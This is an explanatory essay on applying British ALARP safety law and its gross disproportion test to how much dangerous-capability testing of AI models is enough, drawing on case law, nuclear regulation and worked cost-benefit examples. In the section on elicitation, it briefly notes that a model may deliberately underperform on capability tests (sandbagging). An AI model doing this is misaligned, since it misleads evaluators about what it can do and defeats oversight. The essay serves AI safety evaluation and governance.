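# ALARP and the gross disproportion test as a rule for how much dangerous-capability testing is enough

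## The question of how much testing is enough, and the duty called ALARP

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the everyday name for a duty in British safety law. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next safety measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Factories and nuclear power stations work under this duty. AI developers face the same kind of question about how much is enough when they test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. When a test finds nothing, a harder search might still have found something, and a harder search is nearly always possible. Developers have to stop at some point, and they should have a reason for stopping there.

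### Why a failed test proves little

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test a finished model. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the harmful act, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes a precaution, such as withholding release. If it fails, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the ability and is safe to deploy.

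That inference is weak because a score depends on how the evaluators ran the model as well as on the model itself. A model might fail a programming task when it gets only the question and one attempt, then pass it when it gets worked examples, a place to run its code and fifty attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A missed capability is a dangerous ability that the model has but its tests did not reveal.

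One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists methods of elicitation. Evaluators can train the model further on the skill in question (fine-tuning), search for better prompts, connect the model to tools, or build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model work through a task in steps or as several cooperating copies. Under the framework, the developer's effort should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The reviewers scored this passage at 75%. They wanted to know what resources the company assumes such people have and how much computing power it spends on fine-tuning, which the framework leaves vague.

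The amount of testing can matter a great deal. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that on certain multi-step tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version did. The finding covers some tasks and older models, so the effect may differ in size for current ones. But *Frontier Lag* seems right to conclude from such results that a capability claim describes little more than a testing configuration if it omits the elicitation method.

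How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger being tested for. For misuse by outsiders, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify its effort, because it can give its evaluators advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, there is no human attacker to measure against, and evaluators must get close to the limit of what the model can do, perhaps without knowing how. The model may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify a claim of full elicitation in this case. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a narrower example, tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. These tests have no clear standard method of elicitation, and a wrong answer may mean only that the model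 was not disposed to "try hard".

Each further round of elicitation takes computing time for fine-tuning, weeks of engineers' work to build scaffolds, and specialists' time to judge the answers, and it delays the release of the finished model. Evaluators can always find more to try, because they can combine methods and enlarge budgets indefinitely. No developer could therefore keep testing until there is nothing left to find.

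A developer can test too little or too much. If it stops too early, it may release a model with a dangerous ability and without the safeguards that ability called for. If it tests too long, it pays for tests that find nothing and keeps a useful product from its customers. The loss from excessive testing is limited to roughly the price of the tests plus the cost of the delay, and the developer can stop testing at any time. The harm from a missed capability has no comparable limit, and much of it would fall on people who had no say in the testing. A developer also cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

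The developer also sees the bill for testing every month, while a missed capability stays hidden until someone uses it, so a company guided by its own accounts will tend to stop testing early. But delaying a model can hurt people it would have helped, and many rounds of testing will find nothing because there is nothing to find. A usable rule therefore has to favour more testing while setting a point at which it stops.

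### The duty in its simplest form

British safety law has a rule of this kind. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Engineers and regulators more often say ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and treat the two terms as meaning much the same. The person or company with the duty is called the dutyholder. The main regulators here are the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers workplace health and safety across Britain, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the duty on nuclear sites. Either may judge that a dutyholder has fallen short, though a court can make the final decision.

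The test, which the Court of Appeal formulated in 1949, weighs the risk against the sacrifice, meaning the money, time and trouble that a safety measure requires of the dutyholder. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's new staff, describes a presumption that the dutyholder will take the measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

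For the cases in between, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns the test into an inequality. A dutyholder may refuse a measure only if:

**cost of the measure ÷ benefit of the measure > disproportion factor**

The benefit is the harm that the measure would prevent, multiplied by the likelihood of that harm and expressed in pounds. The disproportion factor is the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed before the dutyholder can decline the measure. A factor of 1 gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure must be worth at least what it costs. Gross disproportion means a factor above 1. The law does not fix the number, although regulators have suggested several.

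To weigh preventing a death against spending money, British officials use a figure called the value of preventing a fatality. According to *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to appraising its own proposals, this is the social value of a small change in the risk of death and "is not the value of a life". If a measure lowers each of 1,000 people's chance of dying by one in 1,000, it prevents one death on average, and the figure is the value of that combined reduction in risk. For the general figure, the Green Book refers officials to the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which the department updates regularly. For workplace safety, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output.

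To illustrate the factor, suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing its operator, and a £100,000 guard would remove that risk for the machine's remaining 20 years. The guard would prevent 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 expected deaths. At £2,264,000 per death prevented, that benefit is worth £45,280, so the guard costs about 2.2 times its benefit.

| Disproportion factor | Comparison | Most the employer must spend | Result |
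|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 is above 1 | £45,280 | The employer may refuse the guard |
| 3 | 2.2 is below 3 | £135,840 | The employer must fit the guard |

The risk and the guard are the same in both rows. The rows differ only in how much more than the value of the safety benefit the employer must be prepared to spend.

HSE's worked example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the checklist's 2003 prices, eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, which HSE treats as about the highest likely, the company might have to spend no more than about £93,000. The limit is low because the estimated chance of an explosion is so low. If the true chance were ten times higher, the limit would be too. HSE therefore expects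 dutyholders to show how the result changes when the inputs change. It warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, in which case a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure.

### Good practice before arithmetic

Most dutyholders never need to do this calculation. They start with relevant good practice, which ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reissued in October 2025, defines as the controls that normally reduce a risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. "Good" here means good enough to satisfy the duty, which is a lower standard than best. HSE decides what counts through discussion with employers, trade unions, trade associations and others. If a few firms adopt a stricter standard, it becomes good practice only once HSE has evaluated and recognised it. Relevant good practice has no basis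 in statute, and a dutyholder may take another route if it can show that the alternative protects people at least as well.

Following good practice is usually enough for a familiar hazard, but it is only a starting point for a new or unusual one. ONR reduces the rest of the demonstration to two questions: what more could be done to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it be done? Because the questions come in that order, the dutyholder has to set out its options before it argues against any of them. It cannot show that an option is grossly disproportionate without having considered it.

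Dutyholders can often decide without figures. If a measure is cheap and removes a good deal of risk, HSE expects the dutyholder to take it. If the cost is clearly very high and the gain marginal, the risk is probably ALARP already. Formal cost-benefit analysis is for unclear cases, often in high-hazard industries or with new technology that could have serious consequences. Even then, HSE does not accept a calculation by itself as proof that a risk is ALARP, and a dutyholder cannot use one to avoid following good practice or to justify an intolerable risk.

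On a nuclear site, the operator makes the argument in a safety case, a document that sets out the reasoning and evidence that an activity is safe enough. The site licence requires the operator to produce one, and ONR expects it to show that risks are ALARP. ONR does not consider whether the dutyholder can afford a measure, and it holds small and large companies to the same standard.

### Carrying the duty over to elicitation

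Applying ALARP to elicitation is a proposal, and no AI law so far appears to use the duty to decide how long a developer must keep looking for a dangerous capability. Under the proposal, the developer would be the dutyholder, the measure would be one more round of elicitation, and the sacrifice would be the computing time, staff and delay it requires.

The benefit is harder to estimate. A machine guard protects the operator once installed, but a round of elicitation protects people only if it reveals an ability that earlier rounds missed and the developer acts on it. Its value therefore depends on the chance that earlier rounds missed something, which the developer does not know.

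HSE does not let a company count postponed production as lost production, though the company may claim interest and some extra operating costs. By the same rule, a developer whose testing delays a model by a month could not count a month's revenue as sacrifice if that revenue arrives a month later. The developer would argue that a rival may permanently take some of it, and might be right.

Several authors have already suggested ALARP for AI, though for judging whether a system's overall risk is acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) offered it as a possible "third way" between two stricter wordings in the draft European law, one of which would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), risk above an upper threshold is unacceptable, and risk between that threshold and a lower one must be ALARP. *Is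 Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) deals with engineers who want to use complex models in safety-critical work. Its short definition of the duty refers only to whether further reduction is "disproportionate", omitting "grossly", the word that separates ALARP from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models usually rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. A threshold makes elicitation more important, because the developer has to find out whether its model has reached it, but does not specify how much effort the developer must put into elicitation.

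In risk assessment, if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends ALARP for safety cases about advanced AI partly as a way around this problem, but the gross disproportion inequality has the same problem. If the benefit of testing is infinite, cost divided by benefit is zero whatever the cost, so no sacrifice is ever grossly disproportionate and testing never ends. A developer can use ALARP to decide when to stop only if someone puts a finite estimate on the harm, or if the people judging the case are willing to reason without one.

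Barnett and Thiergart would use a different stopping rule, one that ignores the cost of testing. They want regulation to halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumption that elicitation was adequate, and for high-risk systems they ask that such assumptions hold "with very high probability". ALARP would let testing end while real doubt remained, if the cost of further testing were grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In British nuclear practice, however, ONR accepts that a risk can be unacceptable even when the dutyholder has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. On that view, a developer could prove that it had tested enough and still not be allowed to release the model.

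## Edwards v National Coal Board: how the courts made and questioned the test

The phrase "gross disproportion" entered British safety law through a widow's claim for compensation. Her husband, a coal miner, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*. She sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines, under the Coal Mines Act 1911. Two sections of that Act together placed an absolute duty on mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, according to an advice charity's summary, CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017). An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach.

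The Board's defence, as lawyers usually retell it, was that shoring up every roadway in every mine would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. The Board had to support only the roadways that needed it, so the cost of supporting them all was irrelevant. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adding up the cost of every test it can imagine and comparing the total with the risk. The total would always look absurdly high, but the duty concerns the cost of the next test and what it might find.

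The test comes from Lord Justice Asquith, who held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible" and required the owner to weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble". A law website's note, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, reproduces the passage. The owner meets his burden by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. He must do this weighing before any accident, so hindsight does not count. The Coal Board had not shown such a disproportion, and it lost.

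Read literally, Asquith's words mean that an owner who proves gross disproportion wins, but they leave open whether proving a modest disproportion would also be enough. Regulators have since read the test to mean that it would not, and most of the later argument about the word "gross" is over whether they were right.

Five years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with a mine owner that had checked for danger and missed it. The Court of Appeal's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952) records that a fall of marl, a soft rock, had killed a workman in a gypsum mine. The cause was slickenside, a smooth surface inside the rock along which it can slip. The company had a system of tapping the roof to find loose rock but did not use props, according to the heading of the House of Lords' *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954). In its most extreme form, the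 claimant's argument was that a court should ask only what support engineers could have installed without making the mine unworkable, regardless of what anyone would have thought necessary before the fall.

The Lords found for the company. Slickenside was a very rare danger in the mine, propping would have taken considerable trouble and expense, and props would not have given anything like complete protection. So the weakness of the company's test did not oblige it to add props regardless of the trouble and expense. However, the company could call the danger rare because people had worked the mine for years. A developer whose tests find nothing in a new model has no such history to show that the danger is rare.

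### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made breach of the duty a crime for employers in general. Its general duties give injured people no right to sue, but the older civil cases still influence how courts understand "reasonably practicable", as *Reasonably practicable* points out.

Section 2 protects an employer's own workers. Section 3 requires the employer to run its business so that other people who may be affected "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health and safety", again so far as is reasonably practicable. A duty like section 3's would protect an AI developer's customers and strangers whom those customers might harm.

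Section 3 can apply to a firm even when someone else's act directly causes the injury. In 2009 a lorry ran over and killed Mary Whiting, a 79-year-old passenger, on a pedestrian crossing at Luton Airport. A court acquitted the driver of causing death by careless driving. HSE prosecuted the airport's operator and the small firm that had designed the new road layout, and a jury convicted both. The design firm appealed, arguing that society tolerates the ordinary risk of crossing a road. In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had been right to leave that question to the jury. The crossing had no give-way lines and was 2 metres wide, where the regulations for public zebra crossings required 2.4. A developer whose model helped someone else do harm would be in a similar position to the design firm, since another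 person's act would come between the developer's work and the injury.

Under section 40, once the prosecution has proved that the employer's business exposed people to a real risk, the employer must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

The leading case is *R v Chargot* (2008), which followed the death of a dumper truck driver. Nobody saw the accident or established how it happened. McManus and Balysz (2011) explain in *Sweet tangerine* that the convictions could still stand because the prosecution had only to prove that the employer had not achieved the result the Act requires. The employer then had to prove its defence. Prosecutors did not have to identify the precaution that would have saved the driver.

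This is in tension with the presumption of innocence. Lord Hope, who gave the main judgment in *Chargot*, acknowledged that section 40 "imposes a reverse burden of proof on the employer". In the passage that a New Zealand criminal-law blog quotes in *Don't mention rights* (2008), he drew on an earlier ruling that no rule of thumb can justify such a burden and that courts must look at all the circumstances of the provision. The Lords accepted the reverse burden for workplace safety. A practical argument for it is that an employer knows which precautions it considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them, while a prosecutor has to reconstruct this from outside. An AI developer is in a similar position to the employer because it holds the records of its own tests.

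The burden of proof can matter more than the disproportion factor. Suppose a precaution costs £100,000 and would prevent an accident causing £50 million of harm. The evidence is consistent with any probability of the accident from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200, so the expected benefit is between £10,000 and £250,000. No one can show which part of that range is more likely.

| Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend | Result if the prosecutor must prove the point | Result if the company must prove it |
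|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Between £30,000 and £750,000 | The company wins | The company loses |
| 1 | Between £10,000 and £250,000 | The company wins | The company loses |

The cost of £100,000 falls inside both ranges, so whoever has to prove which side of the limit it lies on will fail. Removing the multiplier therefore doesn't change the result, but moving the burden of proof reverses it. Many decisions about elicitation would look like this one, because nobody knows the chance that earlier rounds missed something. A developer that bore the burden of proof could not stop testing merely because the value of another round was uncertain. It would have to narrow the range first or run the round.

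### The challenge from Europe

The European Commission thought even this arrangement was too lenient on employers. A 1989 directive made employers responsible for their workers' safety and health in every aspect of the job, with no mention of what was reasonably practicable. In 2005 the Commission took the United Kingdom to court for including those words in its own law.

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) sets out both sides' arguments. The Commission did not ask for risk-free workplaces. It accepted that an employer might judge a risk too small to need precautions, but wanted the employer to remain responsible if an accident then happened, except in circumstances close to a natural disaster. It also objected to considering the cost of precautions at all, because the directive's preamble warned against subordinating safety to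 "purely economic considerations".

The British government replied that the defence open to employers was narrow. An employer could escape conviction only by showing a gross disproportion between the risk and the sacrifice, with the risk insignificant by comparison, and the courts ignored the employer's finances. This is the strict reading of Asquith. The government also argued that criminal penalties deter employers better than compensation, which they can insure against, and pointed to Britain's long record of few workplace accidents.

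The court dismissed the Commission's case. It held that the directive did not require employers to be liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the duty required apart from liability. The Commission had to prove the infringement in such proceedings and could not rely on presumptions. The ruling therefore left the British wording in place without declaring it correct. Stewart (2007) complained of the ruling's "more than usually Delphic obscurity" in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers.

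Under the Commission's approach, unlike under ALARP, an AI developer could test as much or as little as it liked but would be liable for any harm that followed, so no court would have to decide how much testing was enough. This works if the developer can pay for the harm and the payment can compensate for the loss. Neither seems likely for the worst harms that people fear from AI.

### Whether "gross" belongs in the test

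In 2011 a judge in Britain's highest court criticised the word "gross" in a case about factory noise. Mrs Baker had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 and lost some of her hearing. Until 1989 her daily noise exposure was between 85 and 90 decibels, within the 90-decibel limit that a 1972 government code recommended. She sued in negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

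In *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court found for the employers by three votes to two. The majority held that a reasonable employer could rely on the official noise code until the late 1980s, and that whether a workplace was "safe" depended on the knowledge and standards of the time. The two dissenting judges thought that employers should have known by 1976 that noise below the code's limit could damage hearing, and could have provided ear protection at no great cost.

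Lord Mance gave the lead judgment. At paragraph 84 he called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on words that require an employer simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) attributes this remark to the Court, but Lord Mance introduced it with "in my view". The Court did not need the remark to decide the case, because the employers won on the ground that they had followed an official code that reflected what people knew at the time.

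Lower courts must follow only the reasoning on which a higher court's decision rests, so the better view is that paragraph 84 is an *obiter* remark, made in passing, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow. Lord Mance was also interpreting the 1961 Act in a civil claim, although the 1974 Act uses the same phrase. Still, a remark in the lead judgment of the highest court carries weight, and Lord Saville agreed with that judgment. If the Supreme Court hears a case that depends on the word "gross", the paragraph will give an employer good material for an argument. HSE and ONR still apply the Edwards test, though in November 2025 a government taskforce proposed replacing it through legislation.

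American law shows what the test would look like with no multiplier. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), two years before Edwards, a federal appeals court considered a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reduced negligence to three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the loss it would cause (L). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

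**B < P × L**

With a disproportion factor, k, the British test becomes a duty to take the precaution unless:

**B > k × P × L**

Hand's formula is the case where k equals 1. The multiplier k raises the limit most, in pounds, where the expected harm is greatest. It also gives some protection against estimates of P that are too low. If k is 3, a company that underestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of three will still reach the limit that Hand's formula gives for the true chance.

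British negligence law has no multiplier either. Under the passage quoted in *Morris v West Hartlepool Steam Navigation*, a 1956 House of Lords case, an employer has to weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an accident against the difficulty and expense of the precaution. Lord Cohen added that a clearly established practice weighs heavily in the defendant's favour and leaves the claimant with a heavy burden in proving negligence. Lord Mance's reading would bring the statutory duty close to this balance, but section 40 would still require the employer to prove its side of the calculation. Under that version of the rule, a developer could stop testing once it could show that the difficulty and expense of another round outweighed the benefit.

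### What counts as a risk

Section 40 helps a prosecutor only after the prosecutor has shown that there is a risk. Inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers at a building belonging to London's Science Museum, and HSE prosecuted the trustees although nobody had fallen ill. The trustees argued that the prosecution had shown no actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal rejected this in 1993, taking "risk" to include "a possibility of danger", according to the case digest *Health and Safety* (2018). Lord Justice Steyn thought the trustees' narrower meaning would greatly weaken a central part of the Act.

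More recently, the courts applied this meaning to a company that was looking for a fault. In 2018 Exolum, which runs Britain's main network of fuel pipelines, suspected that a temporary clamp on a pipe in Lincolnshire was leaking, and it sent workers to dig down and look. The company's policy for a suspected leak was to lower the pressure and switch to a less flammable fuel. Its managers decided to do neither, so the pipe still held petrol at about 55 times atmospheric pressure. Pure petrol appeared in a vent pipe that morning, and later the project manager on site reported a strong smell of fuel. The managers told him to carry on. When the diggers exposed the clamp, it was dripping fast.

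In *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024), the Court of Appeal refused Exolum leave to appeal against its conviction but cut its fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million. Exolum argued that the danger had been hypothetical because a drip could not have caused a fire or explosion. The court disagreed, because nobody knew the size of the leak until the digging was over, and it was "pure chance" that it was not larger. The court also held that whether a foreseeable risk exists is a question of objective fact, so it did not matter that senior managers had not expected a significant leak. By the same reasoning, a developer's sincere belief that its model was harmless would not settle whether there was a risk.

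Lord Hope said in *Chargot* that the Act is not concerned with trivial or fanciful risks. In *R v Porter* (2008), a case about a child who died after jumping from a step at school, the Court of Appeal found no evidence of a real risk, as opposed to the risks of everyday life. One reason was that the school's two playgrounds had other steps, many walls, a raised bed and a fire escape from which a child might jump, and none of them had caused a problem. The absence of accidents was evidence of low risk because children had had so many chances to have one. A thousand failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability from a model are the same kind of evidence only if the attempts would probably have succeeded had the model had that capability.

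The courts also changed their minds about whether a risk has to be foreseeable. In 2009 the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors did not have to prove foreseeability. Two years later, in *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia*, it followed *Baker* in accepting that foreseeability bears on whether a risk exists. One of Tangerine's workers had died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine, and the company argued that it could not have foreseen his inexplicable failure to isolate the machine first. In Veolia's case, a passing vehicle had killed a litter collector at the roadside.

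Both companies lost. McManus and Balysz explain that the risk, such as a machine crushing someone, has to be foreseeable, but the sequence of events that leads to it does not. Lord Justice Hughes said that the Act imposes "a duty on employers to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". McManus and Balysz doubt that the change will affect many cases. They are probably right about familiar machinery, but the change could matter much more for a technology whose dangers people are still discovering.

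### A danger nobody has yet observed

Suppose a developer has tested a model for the ability to help make a biological weapon and found nothing. The danger is still foreseeable in the sense that Hughes meant, because developers already test for it. The developer does not have to foresee the particular prompt or tool that would bring the ability out, just as Tangerine did not have to foresee why a worker would reach into a running machine. So the developer probably could not defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted that prompt or tool.

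The harder problem is proving that this model poses a material risk. If the ability comes to light after release, the prosecution can cite it as evidence, as it could an accident. Before then, it has less evidence. The trade magazine SHP reported that the Lords in *Chargot* confirmed that prosecutors may need more evidence when there has been no injury. In the Science Museum case, the inspectors had found bacteria, and in Exolum's there was petrol in the vent pipe. A regulator examining an untested ability might have nothing comparable, because the best evidence of the risk would come from the tests that the developer had declined to run. A near-success in earlier tests might be enough, or the discovery of the same ability in a similar model. Without such evidence, the developer might never have to justify stopping its tests.

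So the reverse burden in section 40 would not be enough to make a developer justify its testing before release. The law would have to presume that certain kinds of model are risky, or require a safety case from every developer of such a model, as ONR does from the operator of a nuclear site. Under either rule, the developer would have to justify its testing even if no one had yet found a danger.

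The duty is even less likely to cover a kind of danger that nobody has yet described. In *Larner v British Steel* (1993), the Court of Appeal found for a worker injured when a structure failed because of an undetected crack, without asking whether his employer could have foreseen the danger. O'Leary's *Loud & clear?* reports that the Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Baker*. An employer is now judged by what people in its position knew or ought to have known at the time. A developer that missed a wholly new kind of ability would therefore have a strong defence, however little it had spent on looking.

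*Baker* also suggests that companies may have an incentive not to study risks, because those that know more can become liable sooner. Two of the companies understood by the start of 1983 that noise below 90 decibels would harm some workers, and they were potentially liable from 1985. The average employer, which knew less, had until 1990. A developer that studied its models closely could likewise become liable years before a rival that did not. The duty to think about things that are not obvious weakens this incentive, since a company cannot simply choose ignorance. But the duty may have little effect when the present level of care is enough under an official standard. In the knitting industry, the 1972 code protected the average employer for almost 18 years, while noise below its limit damaged Mrs Baker's hearing.

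## Sizewell B: how nuclear regulators put numbers on gross disproportion

The disproportion factors that British regulators use come from a public inquiry in the 1980s into a plan to build a nuclear reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested to the inquiry how many times greater than the benefit the cost of a safety measure should be before a company could refuse it. ONR still gives his figures in its guide.

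| People at risk | Level of risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Any | Up to 3 |
| The public | Low | About 2 |
| The public | High | About 10 |

These figures never became law, and HSE describes them as a starting point for its nuclear inspectors. It has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross and expects inspectors to judge each case separately. A company whose measure costs four times its benefit therefore cannot tell from the figures alone whether the disproportion is gross.

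Locke's scale also leaves open what makes a public risk "high". A reactor accident could harm thousands of people and still be very unlikely to harm any particular neighbour of the plant. The neighbour's risk would suggest a factor of about 2, while the size of the accident would suggest one closer to 10. HSE tells companies to consider both. Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) interviewed inspectors and companies for *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, a study that ONR commissioned, and came across only one such factor. It was 10, apparently because the hazard was so large. Anyone applying the scale to AI would have to settle the same question, since a weapon built with a model's help might pose a tiny risk to each person but threaten many people.

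### Risks that people will tolerate

Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, thought that risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. In his 1986 report he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of nuclear risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate. Many experts disliked the idea because they thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. Some also expected public discussion to provoke objections to things that had not bothered anyone before.

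HSE published its answer, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comment and another inquiry, this one into a reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. The document distinguishes between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. HSE used this distinction to divide risks into three regions.

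| Region | What follows for the operator |
|---|---|
| Intolerable | It cannot justify the activity in any ordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | It may carry on if it has reduced the risk to ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | The regulator need not ask for more, provided the risk really is this low |

HSE listed some familiar risks for comparison. High-risk groups in industries such as mining had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year. The yearly chance of dying was about 1 in 1 million from a gas fire or explosion at home, and about 1 in 10 million from lightning.

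Within the tolerable region, HSE expects operators to spend proportionately more as the risk rises. Locke's factors make this increase steep. Suppose a measure would halve a risk to the public. If the risk is ten times higher, the measure prevents ten times as much harm. If the factor also rises from 2 to 10, the most the operator must spend rises fiftyfold. At the lower end of the region, HSE thought it might not be worth spending anything.

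ONR has since turned the regions into nine numerical targets for different kinds of risk, such as the risk to different groups of people. Each target has an upper figure, the Basic Safety Level, and a lower one, the Basic Safety Objective. A risk above the Level is unacceptable, and one below the Objective is broadly acceptable. ONR expects a new plant to meet at least the Levels, and the Objectives where reasonably practicable.

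The targets mainly help ONR decide where to direct its attention. The legal duty applies whatever the size of the risk, so an operator that meets an Objective may still have to do more. HSE's lawyers, quoted by Radov and colleagues, thought that courts would look for gross disproportion even at broadly acceptable levels if the risk was "more than fanciful". But ONR does not usually seek further improvements below the Objective, so operators can often stop there, although the law sets no numerical target.

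HSE also expected to set tighter benchmarks for new plants as technology improved. Critics now say nuclear regulation is too cautious, and *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) names risk aversion as one of three regulatory causes of high cost and delay. Some authors have proposed upper and lower thresholds for AI that are structured like the nuclear ones. But to use them as ONR does, an AI regulator would first need to estimate how much risk a model poses, which capability tests are supposed to help it do.

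### What the factor does to the sum

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £10 billion of harm. It will run for 40 years, and a £20 million measure would remove the risk entirely. Without discounting, the benefit of the measure is:

**1/100,000 × £10 billion × 40 = £4 million**

The measure costs five times its benefit, so the operator must install it if the factor is 10 but may refuse if the factor is 2. The last column of the table shows the minimum annual probability of the accident at which the operator would have to spend the £20 million.

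| Disproportion factor | Most the operator must spend | Yearly chance at which the measure becomes compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | £8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 3 | £12 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| 10 | £40 million | 1 in 200,000 |

Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, lowers the limits slightly. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5%, because it assumes people value safety more as they grow richer. At 1.5%, the benefit falls to about £3 million and the ratio rises to 6.7. This is still between 2 and 10, so the results at those factors stay the same.

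The factor can also move to a different place in the sum. Let C be the cost of the measure, p the yearly probability of the accident, L the loss it would cause, T the number of years and D the disproportion factor. The operator may refuse the measure if:

**C > D × (p × L × T)**

Because the order of multiplication does not matter, this is the same as:

**C > p × (D × L) × T**

The second line is ordinary expected-loss reasoning with a larger loss. Applying a factor of 10 has the same effect as valuing £10 billion of harm at £100 billion, or assuming the accident is ten times more likely, and then doing an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. So anyone who defends a factor of 10 should be able to explain why the stated loss or probability is too low, or why this harm deserves more weight than its monetary value.

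### Reasons for a multiplier

Fairness is one possible reason for the multiplier, since the people at risk are often not the people who gain, but it does not explain how the factor varies. HSE gave the example of a dam, which endangers people nearby while people further away share its benefits. It also observed that people accept far less risk when others impose it than when they choose it themselves. If fairness explained the multiplier, the public should always get a higher factor than workers, because workers are paid. Yet on Locke's scale a worker may get 3 and a member of the public at low risk only 2. Fairness also does not explain why the factor should rise with the risk, since people living near a safer plant gain no more from it than people living near a more dangerous one.

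Fairness is an even weaker reason when the public pays for the measure. Taxpayers fund the clean-up of Britain's old nuclear sites, and Radov and colleagues object that public money spent at a factor of 2 might have saved lives elsewhere. Fairness is a better reason for AI, where a developer's owners and customers would get most of the benefit of stopping tests early, while strangers could be harmed.

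A multiplier could also protect against estimates that are too low. Suppose the experts in the example cannot decide between a yearly chance of 1 in 1 million and one of 1 in 10,000, so they settle on 1 in 100,000. If the two are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 20,000, or five times the compromise. The benefit is then £20.2 million, and the £20 million measure is worth buying without a multiplier. In this case, applying a factor of 5 to the compromise only corrects an error in the calculation. An analyst who started from the average and then applied the factor would count the same uncertainty twice.

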